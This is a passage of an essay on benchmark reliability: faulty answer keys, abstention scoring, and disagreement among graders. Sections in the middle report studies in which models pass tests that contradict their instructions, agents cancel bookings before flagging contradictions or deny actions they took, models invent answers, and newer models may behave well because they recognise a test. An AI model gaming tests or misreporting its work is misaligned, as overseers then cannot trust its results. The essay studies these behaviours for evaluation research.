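The 95% and 84% figures are precision, the share of flagged items that are faulty. A method can have high precision and still miss most of the faults. Of the 874 items that Land and Bikel's method flagged, 81% (about 708) had a wrong key or no single best answer. So did 3% (about 549) of the other 18,290. By this rough estimate, the method found only about 56% of the items with these problems.

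Even that estimate depends on an AI model's judgement. Having people review about 20,000 items was impractical, so GPT-5.4 judged which keys were wrong, using other models' arguments for and against them. The 95% figure also leaves out items that GPT-5.4 labeled subjective. People who reviewed the top of the list found that GPT-5.4 sometimes marked a key as correct when "subjective" would have been more accurate.

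Item Z in the table shows how a valid item can look faulty. Suppose its key is right and only the strongest model can solve it. The next three models choose the same tempting wrong answer, and the two weakest guess correctly. The correlation is negative, but if reviewers void the item for that reason, they remove evidence that the strongest model can do something the others can't.

Without the lucky guesses, the correlation would be positive but could still be small. If only one of 100 models passes an item, and that model's total score is 2.5 standard deviations above average, the correlation is 0.25. This value can't show whether the model had a rare ability or happened to match a wrong answer key.

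Land and Bikel saw a pattern similar to item Z's in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Their method flagged six of 165 items, apparently because weak models answered almost at random while stronger ones agreed on a plausible wrong answer. They counted all six as false alarms because experts had validated the questions, but they did not recheck the keys, so some could still be faulty. Because a tempting wrong answer and a wrong key can produce the same results, Land and Bikel use the flags to choose items for review rather than to relabel them.

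The choice of models also affects which items look suspicious. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ordered six models by performance and flagged items on which success did not rise in that order. They flagged 3.8% of GSM8K using six models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and 28.1% using six from several families. On GPQA they flagged between 48% and 58%, depending on the models, far more than Land and Bikel's 4% of the Diamond set. None of these numbers should be read as a flaw rate.

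Larger and more varied groups of models give better results. In Land and Bikel's tests, precision among the top 100 items was 98% with all 114 models and 71% with seven. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. That may be hard to arrange for a new or private test.

### When models help correct the key

If reviewers adopt the answer most models gave as the new key, those models get the mark automatically, and a model that was right when most were wrong loses it. Using several models as reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes.

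Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes 222 cases in which an AI model misclassified material from messaging campaigns. GPT-4.1, from a different company, classified the same material without seeing the first model's labels. It chose the correct label in 21.6% of cases and the same wrong label in 65.8%. There were three possible labels, so if its errors had been split evenly between the two wrong ones, it would have repeated the first model's mistake in about 39% of cases.

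Land and Bikel checked whether GPT-5.4 had influenced their ranking, since it was both a judge of the answer keys and one of the 114 models ranked. Removing its results hardly changed the order, but this could not rule out a bias that GPT-5.4 shared with the other 113 models.

### Remedies and their cost

The most direct remedy for one-sided review is to check a random sample of both passes and failures. Suppose a model passes 700 of 1,000 tasks. Reviewers pick 100 passes and 100 failures at random and find that 14 of the passes were undeserved and 50 of the failures should have been passes. The corrected score is 0.7 × 86% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 75%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. This method estimates the score without identifying all the faulty items.

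Reviewing the sample also takes much less time than a full review. Dan and colleagues' 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, about two hours per task. At that rate, the sample would take about 400 hours and all 1,000 tasks about 2,000.

Checking unflagged items turns up faults that a targeted search misses. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to audit 34 randomly chosen tasks from a collection of benchmarks, and the collection's maintainers then reviewed all 34 by hand. The agents flagged 14 tasks, 12 of which were faulty, but missed a wrong answer, a grader whose results varied from run to run, and a question with two plausible answers. If they missed no other faulty tasks, they found 12 of 15.

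A blind review can produce a much less favorable result. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), an AI judge decided whether forecasts about research had come true. Eight annotators labelled 340 cases, including some the judge had rejected, without seeing its verdicts. By their labels, the judge's precision was 46%, and it had found only about 4% of the forecasts that came true. An earlier study with a different procedure had given very different results. The annotators often disagreed and had only brief instructions, so their labels may not be the right standard either.

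Hiding information from reviewers takes little effort. They can judge a response without knowing which model wrote it or how it scored, and see the existing answer key only after choosing their own answer. The evidence that this helps is mostly indirect. In the messaging study, showing GPT-4.1 the earlier wrong label cut its correction rate from 21.6% to 11.3%. In another 219 cases, where the original label was right, showing it a wrong one lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%. In its SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI had its engineers form their own view of each task before they saw the automated analysis.

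Before they see how their rules affect scores, reviewers can also decide what counts as a fault, which remedy it gets and how much evidence a change requires. Otherwise a developer could keep looking for faults until its model passes a threshold.

Li, Fan and Zhuang's *Auditing the Audit* (2026) shows such a rule restraining the people who wrote it. They registered a plan to test whether edits to items in five safety benchmarks changed scores only when they should. They later dropped a planned human check. The plan already covered that possibility, so they renamed their main measure and withdrew the claims that depended on the check.

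The plan didn't prevent programming errors. In one version of the code, a formatting change was never passed to the scoring program, so every "edited" prompt on two benchmarks was identical to the original. While fixing this kind of error, the researchers introduced another, which they noticed only by inspecting the raw output.

Publishing a numbered version with a list of corrections and new scores lets others check their effect. Buchanan and colleagues did this for Terminal-Bench 2.0, repairing 28 of its 89 tasks and rerunning 19 combinations of models and software. On five tasks, the pass rate rose from 15% or less to over 50%, mainly because the original tests had rejected valid solutions. Other repairs removed undeserved credit. Scores changed by up to 12 points, and the two weakest systems lost accuracy, but none of the 19 moved more than three places in the ranking. As with Humanity's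 Last Exam, the ranking changed much less than the scores, even though these corrections made some tasks easier to pass and others harder.

For tasks with too little time or memory, Buchanan and colleagues generally allowed at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and tests needed, instead of adjusting the limits until the pass rates looked right. Twelve of the 28 tasks had broken since release because outside software or websites had changed, so even a thorough correction will need updating.

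The main burden of correcting a benchmark is rerunning models. *Every Benchmark is Broken* called for a corrected Terminal-Bench 2.1 and suggested rerunning only the changed tasks. A benchmark maintainer replied that even this is laborious, that companies often withdraw old models, and that frequent changes make it harder to compare results over time.

Regrading saved responses can avoid the need to run models again after a repair. *CodeAssay* (2026), a coding benchmark, found weak tests by writing incorrect solutions that passed them. It increased the number of checks on 135 tasks from 814 to 1,242 and regraded every saved program under both the old and new tests. But saved responses are not enough when a repair is meant to stop cheating. Luo and colleagues blocked a shortcut that a model had used and confirmed that the recorded cheat no longer worked, but the same hidden information was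 still available by another route. Only new attempts could show whether models would find that route.

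## Should the tested model have to answer?

Some faulty items will stay in a test however carefully reviewers search it. Many benchmarks require an answer to every item, so a model that objects to a faulty one scores zero on it. This rule has advantages even on a test with some bad items, though it seems unfair.

### What a forced answer is good for

Requiring every model to answer every question keeps their scores comparable, because models that can skip questions in effect take different tests. LAB-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of practical biology research tasks, allows skipping. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), a paper about a literature-search tool, reports several models' results on LAB-Bench's questions about biological databases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 25% of them and GPT-4o answered 47%. Claude got more of its answers right (51% against 43%), but it may have skipped more of the hard questions.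 The skipped questions are missing data, so Claude's accuracy on the full set could have been anywhere from 13%, if it had got them all wrong, to 87%, if it had got them all right.

Forcing an answer also prevents a model from looking accurate by answering only the one question it is surest about. And people often want a best guess. A mechanic deciding which part of an engine to check first would like to know the most likely cause of the problem, even if its probability is only 30%.

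### What it measures on a faulty item

If an item is faulty, a forced answer mostly measures how well the model guesses what the author had in mind. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, includes 150 questions that come close to this by design. Each names a study that a panel of medical experts left out of a review, and asks for the panel's reason. Laurent and colleagues inspected the questions to make sure an expert could work out the answer from the study's design and the research question. But a poor study can deserve exclusion for several reasons, and a model might name a good one that the panel didn't write down.

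For another set of questions in the benchmark, an expert inserted one error into a laboratory procedure, and the model is asked what went wrong. Models tend to suggest several changes, so the prompt tells them to give a single important error. If the procedure also has a flaw that the expert missed, a model that reports that flaw instead will lose the mark.

Automated checks can have the same effect. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes an AI agent's failures on the benchmark's questions about biological sequences. In some, the agent used a scientifically plausible method that did not match the checker's assumptions. In others, its analysis was largely right but its answer had the wrong units or number of decimal places.

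Forcing an answer also rewards confident guessing. When a wrong answer and a blank both score zero, even a 1% chance of being right is worth taking. Training can encourage guessing too. Kirichenko and colleagues compared successive training stages of Tülu 3, an open family of models. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, made the models less likely to abstain when they should. The researchers suspect that such a clear-cut reward pushes models towards definite answers.

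### Scoring that permits abstention

The simplest way to permit abstention is to make it one of the options. LitQA2, the part of LAB-Bench about research papers, offers "Insufficient information to answer this question". According to *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), a model that picks this option normally gets "Unsure" instead of right or wrong, but the choice counts as correct on questions where the key is "null".

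Testers can then report coverage, precision and accuracy. Coverage is the share of questions the tested model answers, and precision is the share of those answers that are right. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model gets right, so an abstention counts as a failure. Accuracy equals coverage multiplied by precision. The table gives these figures for the database questions in LAB-Bench, and its last column shows what the score would be if testers deducted a mark for each wrong answer.

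| | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy | Score with −1 for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 86.6% | 86.3% | 74.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 46.7% | 42.8% | 20.0% | −6.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.4% | 50.6% | 12.8% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.4 has almost three times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy, but their penalised scores are nearly equal because each was right on about half the questions it answered. GPT-4o has higher accuracy than Claude but lower precision and a lower penalised score.

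A penalty makes it worthwhile for a model to abstain when it is unsure. Suppose a right answer earns 1 mark, a wrong one costs k marks and an abstention scores 0. A model that has probability p of being right can expect

p − k(1 − p)

marks from answering. This is more than zero when p(1 + k) > k, so answering pays when

p > k/(1 + k).

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and an abstention scores zero. If k is 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. The break-even point rises to 75% if k is 3 and 90% if k is 9. With no penalty it is zero, and the model should always guess. A tester who wants answers only above a confidence of t can set k to t/(1 − t). NEET gives four marks for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong one, so k is ¼ and the break-even point is 20%. A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so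 it gains marks on average.

The penalty works as an incentive only if the models know about it in advance. The penalty in the table was applied afterwards, to answers from models that had no reason to expect it.

Penalties also make faulty keys do more harm. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer loses 1 + k marks compared with what it deserved, instead of just 1. A model that accounts for faulty keys might even score better by abstaining. Suppose it assigns 95% probability to an answer, and 10% of the keys are wrong. Its chance of matching the key is then about 0.95 × 0.9, or 86%. With a k of 9, it should abstain because answering raises its expected score only if that chance is above 90%. A test with heavy penalties therefore needs a lower flaw rate than one without penalties.

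A model that is allowed to abstain may not do so. *EMBL AI Librarian* describes a test of GPT-5.4 on 91 LitQA2 questions without the multiple-choice options. The model could abstain, but without access to the literature it answered every question and got 17.6% right. With the search tool, it answered 95.6% of the questions, and 82.6% of those answers were right.

### Questions with no answer on purpose

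*AbstentionBench* draws on 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 questions on which a model should abstain. Some lack information, like the one about the dog's medicine. Others rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion as if it were a fact, or concern events after the model's training.

Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often each of 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 abstained when it should have. The results ranged from almost always, on a set of questions that nobody can answer, to almost never, on a set of medical cases. Larger models did hardly any better than small ones.

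Two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they came from. Their written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. Allowing one of them to reason for longer made it more accurate, but no better at abstaining and sometimes worse. A prompt describing when to abstain did improve abstention.

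The benchmark's grader, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, was 88% accurate on responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. Its accuracy could differ on the two models behind the 24% figure.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, also measure over-abstention, the share of answerable questions that a model declines. They separate three causes of abstention. A question can be ambiguous, such as "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?", because more than one film has that title. It can be outside the model's knowledge, such as who wrote an invented novel. Or it can ask for help with something harmful, which the model's safety training leads it to decline. Only ambiguity suggests a fault in the question, so recording just that a model abstained is little use for finding bad items.

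In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. They wrote a program that generated 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out the first task in each pair. The second is the same except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as two official records that disagree about which version of a document is current. An agent passes the pair only if it does the first task and declines the second or asks about it. An agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses. An agent that acts at random with probability q passes a pair with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%.

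Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, all released by May 2026, with 59.5% of pairs against an average of 45.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. Gemini did 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and declined 65.4% of those it should have declined, while Opus did 76.5% and declined 79.0%. A single score would not show that Gemini attempts too many tasks and Opus declines somewhat too many.

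An agent can also object too late. When given contradictory instructions for rebooking a flight, seven models cancelled the existing booking before pointing out the contradiction. Agents took the action and then denied doing so in 2.6% of the runs where they should have abstained.

Liu and colleagues caught most of these false claims by checking the log of the agent's actions as well as having GPT-5.4 grade the agent's final message. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 17 models tested. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and judged 94% to 98% of them well designed, but that review covered the tasks, not GPT-5.4's verdicts.

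### Tests that contradict the instructions

When writing code, a model can resolve a conflict between the tests and the instruction without telling anyone. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks so that no solution could both pass them and follow the instruction. They told the models to put the instruction first, so a model that passed had followed the tests instead.

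GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one test expected a wrong result, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On shorter programming problems with one wrong test, it passed 2.9%. A prompt telling GPT-5 to stop and explain any flawed test reduced its pass rate on short problems with contradictory tests to 1%, from 92% under a loose prompt.

Letting the model stop also helped. Normally, a model that failed the tests got feedback and had to try again, which is a way of forcing an answer. When models could instead flag the task for a human and end the run, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and OpenAI o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option lowered scores on the original tasks only slightly.

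Newer models do better, with exceptions. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026) gave 44 model versions the same 20 small programming tasks, each under three levels of pressure. Four of the five tests for each task agreed with the instructions and one contradicted them. The models satisfied the contradictory test in 64% of runs. The table compares each family's last version from before July 2026 with the newest one tested.

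| Family | Last version before July 2026 | Newest version tested | Newest version's reports mentioning the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Sonnet 5: 80% | Haiku 5.5: 0% | 92% |
| GPT | GPT-5.5: 100% | GPT-6.1 Sol: 0% | 87% |
| Gemini | 3.5 Flash: 100% | 4 Argon: 13% | 57% |
| Qwen | 3.7 Plus: 68% | 3.8 Max: 17% | 97% |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro: 67% | V4.1 Flash: 43% | 85% |
| Kimi | K2.6: 83% | K3.1 Pro: 90% | 17% |

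The last column comes from a keyword search that missed some reports, so the true figures are probably higher. Ability does not explain the differences, since nearly all the solutions passed the four sound tests, whether or not they also passed the bad one. Ozer and colleagues caution that newer models may behave better because they recognise the situation as a test. They noticed the change in July 2026 only after seeing the data.

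These tasks were themselves ill-posed in one respect. The prompt asked for a function that met a written specification but also said that the task would be accepted only when all tests passed, and it did not say which mattered more. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, had used the same tasks with seven models and then added a sentence that gave the specification priority and invited the model to report any conflict. With that sentence, none of the models satisfied the contradictory test in 280 runs, and they reported the conflict in 279. Without it, five of the seven satisfied the test in 88% of comparable runs.

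So on small tasks like these, much of what looks like cheating is a choice between two readings of an unclear instruction. But GPT-5 satisfied many of the altered SWE-bench tests despite clear instructions not to, so unclear instructions don't explain all of it. The model's report to the user also matters. In Ozer and Nti's original runs, Kimi K3 satisfied the bad test in 83 of 120 runs, but its response clearly explained the conflict in 70 of those, so the user could have corrected it. Gemini 3.6 Flash satisfied the test every time, and its responses never clearly explained the conflict.

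Models that are willing to satisfy a bad test may also be more willing to make up answers. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* describes a correlation across many models between cheating on tasks and inventing plausible answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a nonexistent software tool. The post calls this weak evidence of a general tendency.

### When a model says the item is faulty

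Marking every objection wrong, as most benchmarks do, gives a test's maintainers no reason to read the objections. Accepting every objection would be no better, since a model could then object to whatever it found hard. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents write tests from a specification, has a useful standard for a justified objection. When one of these tests fails, an AI reviewer decides whether the test or the specification is to blame. To blame the specification, the reviewer must quote the misleading sentence and give the program output that conflicts with it, and the verdict does not count unless the quotation is word for word. The reviewer must also distinguish a specification that is wrong from one that does not address the point, and should blame the specification only if clearer wording would probably have prevented the failure.

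The same standard would work for a tested model. For the question that asks for the boiling point of water "on a mountain" and offers 50, 90, 100 and 120 °C, replying "The question is unclear" would not be enough. The model could justify its objection by pointing out that the question gives no height, and that water boils at about 90 °C at 3,000 metres but about 98 °C at 600 metres, so the nearest option depends on the mountain. Anyone can check that, and a model that did not understand boiling points could not have written it. Objecting that a question about water "at sea level" does not mention the weather would not be justified, because the weather changes air pressure too little to affect which option is closest.

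If reviewers uphold an objection, they should apply the remedy to every model's score. Voiding the item only for the model that objected would mean scoring the models on different tests. On an item that is unanswerable by design, the objection should be marked correct. An unfounded objection could lose as many points as a wrong answer. If an upheld objection also earned as many points as a right answer, a model would do best to object only when its objection was more likely to be upheld than its best answer was to match the key.

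Testers can also ask the model for any objection it has and the answer it would give if it had to choose. They could then calculate a forced score and one that permits abstention from the same run. Asking for objections may change how a model approaches the task, but Zhong and colleagues found no significant effect on scores for the short programming problems when the tests were sound.

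## What should be done when graders disagree?

Two competent graders may disagree about whether a model's objection to an item is justified. They may also disagree about any response that a program cannot check, such as an essay, medical advice or a reply to a dangerous request. Reviewers disagreed even about items in Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, which were supposed to have definite answers. The right remedy depends on why the graders disagree.

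### Slips, vague rubrics and differences in values

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement. The study used 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a harmful reply. The same 123 raters judged every conversation only on whether the chatbot had responded safely.

Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even though the chatbot's reply was fine. These raters misunderstood or misapplied the instructions, so the remedy is to explain the task again and have them re-mark the responses.

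Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts who set the reference labels considered this safe, but the policy left it unclear whether changing the subject was enough. Regrading alone would not help, because careful graders could still read the policy in two ways. The test's makers need to rewrite the rubric, the written criteria that graders apply, and then have the responses regraded.

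Raters can also agree on what a rule means and still differ about what is harmful. One user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. If informed people still differ after talking it over, it is more honest to keep the spread of verdicts, for example "60% safe, 40% unsafe", than to treat the smaller group as mistaken.

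The flat-Earth reply also changes the subject, so a clearer rubric could settle how to score it. But somebody would have to decide which group's view to write into it. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between values.

Doctors' verdicts give an idea of how much clearer items could reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed a benchmark in which doctors judge whether an AI model's answer to a health question meets a given criterion. The doctors split on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. For 8,526 cases, a separate group of doctors had recorded whether the question involved uncertainty and why. The graders split on 28.0% of the cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was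 no uncertainty.

If supplying the missing information brought the 28.0% down to 13.2%, the split rate across all 8,526 cases would fall from about 19% to 13%. That would be useful, but most of the disagreement would remain. Some of it may be slips, but no doctor graded the same case twice, so nobody can say how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same borderline biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

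### Raw agreement and kappa

Test makers usually report how often their graders agree. Raw agreement is the share of responses on which two graders give the same verdict. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict, given how often each uses each verdict. Here are two invented sets of 100 responses.

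| | Unsafe responses are rare | Unsafe responses are common |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders say "unsafe" | 1 | 48 |
| Only the first says "unsafe" | 2 | 2 |
| Only the second says "unsafe" | 2 | 2 |
| Both say "safe" | 95 | 48 |
| Raw agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Chance agreement | 94.2% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.92 |

In the case where unsafe responses are rare, each grader calls three of the 100 responses unsafe. If they assigned those verdicts at random, they would both say "safe" 0.97 × 0.97 = 94.09% of the time and both say "unsafe" 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% of the time, for a total of 94.18%. Their observed agreement is 96%, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.9418) ÷ (1 − 0.9418), or 0.31.

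Despite their high raw agreement of 96%, the graders agreed on only one of the five responses that either of them called unsafe. Someone who called every response safe without reading it would agree with each grader 97% of the time, more often than the graders agree with each other, but would have a kappa of 0 with each of them.

Real safety tests often have few unsafe responses. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) found that between 1.5% and 3.1% of responses were harmful, depending on the model. One person marked 161 responses as harmful and another marked 103, so they disagreed on at least 58. A model grader marked 163, and it agreed with the first person more closely than the two people agreed with each other. Checking the model grader against only the first person would therefore overstate its reliability.

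Kappa can still be high when a verdict is rare. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two people judged whether responses were unsafe and agreed on 182 of 183, for a kappa of 0.963. These figures imply that they called only about 15 responses unsafe. The calculation leaves out two responses that a grader rated "uncertain", but counting them as disagreements would still leave raw agreement above 98%.

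How much graders agree depends a good deal on the subject. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, reports an average kappa of 0.31 on whether a response was harmful. Agreement was lowest on pity (0.09) and higher on physical harm. When rating the prompts, each rater gave the highest ratings to the kinds of harm closest to their own disability, which suggests that experience and values explain some of the disagreement.

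Labels can be useful even when kappa is modest. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) used deliberately borderline prompts, drawn from cases that a strong safety filter had misclassified, and kappa was 0.55. A classifier trained on the combined human labels still did slightly better than one trained on the original labels.

### Turning several verdicts into one score

Suppose five graders judge whether each of 100 responses from a model is safe. All five call 90 responses safe and two unsafe. Six others get two "unsafe" votes each, and the last two get three each.

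| Method | Share of responses counted as unsafe |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4 of 100, or 4% |
| A senior grader decides the split cases | From 2% to 10%, depending on the senior grader |
| Drop the split cases | 2 of 92, or 2.2% |
| Average the graders' verdicts | 5.6% |

Majority vote corrects slips well. If five graders each slip independently on 10% of responses, the majority will be wrong on fewer than 1%. It works poorly when the rubric is vague or graders' values differ, because it records a 3–2 split the same way as a unanimous verdict. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered some replies unsafe that the overall majority had called safe. Majority vote also needs at least three graders. In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had only two, so any disagreement was a tie.

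A senior grader can break ties, which works well when that grader knows something the others don't. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* settled five unresolved labels this way and kept the original ratings in its published data, so readers can see how much depended on the senior grader's decisions. But if the graders differ over values, adjudication only replaces their views with one person's.

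Dropping the split cases gives the lowest figure because it removes the eight responses closest to the line between safe and unsafe. In HealthBench, too, doctors mostly agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between. Dropping those cases makes the test easier and rewards vagueness. If the model's two clearly unsafe responses became just unclear enough to divide the graders, its measured unsafe rate would fall from 2.2% to zero. Agreement among the graders would be 100% before and after, because the test makers had removed every disagreement.

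Averaging keeps the borderline cases and gives each one partial weight. The 5.6% is the chance that a randomly chosen grader would call a randomly chosen response unsafe. Test makers can also check a model grader by comparing its stated probability with the share of people who gave each verdict. If two of five people say "unsafe", the model grader's squared error is zero if it gives a 40% probability of "unsafe", 0.4² = 0.16 if it gives 0%, and 0.6² = 0.36 if it gives 100%.

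Borgohain and Mariathas favour keeping the whole distribution of verdicts because it lets evaluators distinguish a model grader that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of doctors. Even an ideal grader would seem to make mistakes if it were compared with a single doctor. When two doctors disagree, the grader can match only one of them, so if they disagree in 22.5% of cases, it could agree with a randomly chosen doctor at most about 89% of the time.

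The main drawback is the cost of extra graders, since two per response are too few to estimate a distribution. Averaging also counts a grader's mistake as an opinion, so test makers should re-mark obvious mistakes first. Anyone who has to block or allow a response still needs a cut-off, such as blocking it if at least 30% of graders call it unsafe.

### A split among Thai bar examiners

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 AI models graded the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Each received the question, the official grading rules, a reference answer and the candidate's essay.

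The examiners disagreed sharply about three answers to a company law question. The candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section that decided the case, an exception protecting people who deal with a company in good faith. Under the grading rules, a right conclusion earns 0 or 1 out of 10 if the reasoning is "unusable" and 7 or 8 if it is "good". The rules do not cover an answer that leaves out a decisive section.

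| Contested answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Examiners' average | Three main models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 | 5.5 to 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 | 5.5 to 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 5.5 to 6 |

The three main models were Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but can handle numerical scores and more than two graders. Over all 15 answers, alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three models. Without the three contested answers, it was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. Dropping those answers would make the examiners look about as consistent as the models and would hide the one point on which the grading rules were incomplete.

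Of the 26 models, 22 gave the contested answers an average of 5 or more, and 16 of those averages fell between 6 and 8, the range that B and C used. Three models averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. No model reproduced A's reading. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest, giving two of the answers 1 and 0.5, but it gave the third answer a 5.5. Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe these results as convergence on the majority view, though the main models often took a middle position and called the reasoning "acceptable".

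Test makers commonly choose a model grader by how closely it matches the average of a human panel. Here, that method would have favored graders that don't share A's reading. On the three contested answers, a model that gave A's scores would be 3.7 points from the panel's average, while one that gave B's scores would be 1.6 points away. A model that gave every contested answer a 5 would look best, at 0.2 points away, although no examiner thought any of those answers deserved a 5.

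High agreement among models therefore doesn't show that they cover the range of views among qualified people. But the study is small, and its minority view belongs to one examiner on one question. A also gave 0 to another answer to that question, which B and C gave 4 and 3, so A may simply have been harsh on that question. Nobody asked A to re-mark the answers. The rules don't cover missing sections, so the obvious remedy is to add a sentence about them and grade the answers again. Until then, test makers could separately report a model grader's scores on the contested answers, so that users know which reading of the rules it follows.

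### When one grader can defend two verdicts

A grader may also find more than one verdict reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Most grading tasks make the grader choose one verdict, so the others the grader found reasonable go unrecorded.

Suppose ten people must say whether a comment is toxic, and four choose "yes" and six "no". Each person may think only their own answer is reasonable, or the six who chose "no" may think "yes" is reasonable too. A moderator who wants to hide any comment that most people think could reasonably be called toxic should leave this one up in the first case, where four people accept "yes", and hide it in the second, where all ten do. The moderator can't work out which case it is from the recorded answers, because they are the same in both.

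Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for when to use it. If that is impossible, graders can mark every verdict they consider reasonable, which the researchers call a response set. For older data, test makers can collect both forced answers and response sets on a small sample and use it to estimate the response sets for the rest. A sample of 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

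Models also differ in which rating they choose when they would accept more than one. When models were forced to choose and rated a summary's fluency as poor, they would also have accepted a good rating about 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. Two model graders can therefore accept similar ratings but give different forced answers, or accept different ratings but give the same forced answer.

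Judging graders by forced answers can lead test makers to choose the wrong one. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that graders chosen by forced answers performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by response sets. In an earlier version of the study, Mistral Small ranked first of eight models at grading toxicity by response sets but seventh by forced answers. The human data contained only forced answers, though, so the researchers simulated people's response sets under a range of assumptions. It is uncertain how often real graders would produce a loss as large as 31%.

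### Is one official reading enough?

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, see a broader danger in having models settle disputed terms. They use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model picking one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle it. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that depict "sex acts", which a state law prohibited. The Bible is a borderline case, but a "yes" or "no" from the model hides that, along with the reasons on each side.

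Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that when reasonable people disagree about a question, unanimous graders would create a false consensus. They discuss an experiment in which several model graders applied the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. The graders disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit in 85% of scenarios, and the researchers who ran the experiment wanted to refine the principles until the graders agreed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that people reasonably disagree about humanity's benefit too. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often the harm of false consensus occurs. They also accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful.

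Someone who runs a test could answer that a single published standard is necessary, even if imperfect, because a candidate has to pass or fail. If every developer could choose its own reading of "harmful", each would be tempted to choose one that suited its model, and nobody could compare the results. A published standard also gives people something to challenge. When India's testing agency accepted two answers to the NEET question about atoms, other candidates could contest the decision in court because the agency had announced it and given reasons. If there had been only a spread of verdicts, they would not have known what they were contesting or who was responsible.

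Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept part of this. They point out that when institutions settle a meaning, the decision usually has identifiable authors and traceable reasoning, and people can appeal against it. They object that a model's verdict typically lacks all three. If a named board published and defended the rubric, and a model grader only applied it, that would address much of their objection.

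A more precise rubric would not resolve every disagreement between graders, because no rubric covers every case. "Harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a rubric can specify which. But even "emotional harm" has no sharp boundary, so the model grader would still have to judge borderline responses itself.

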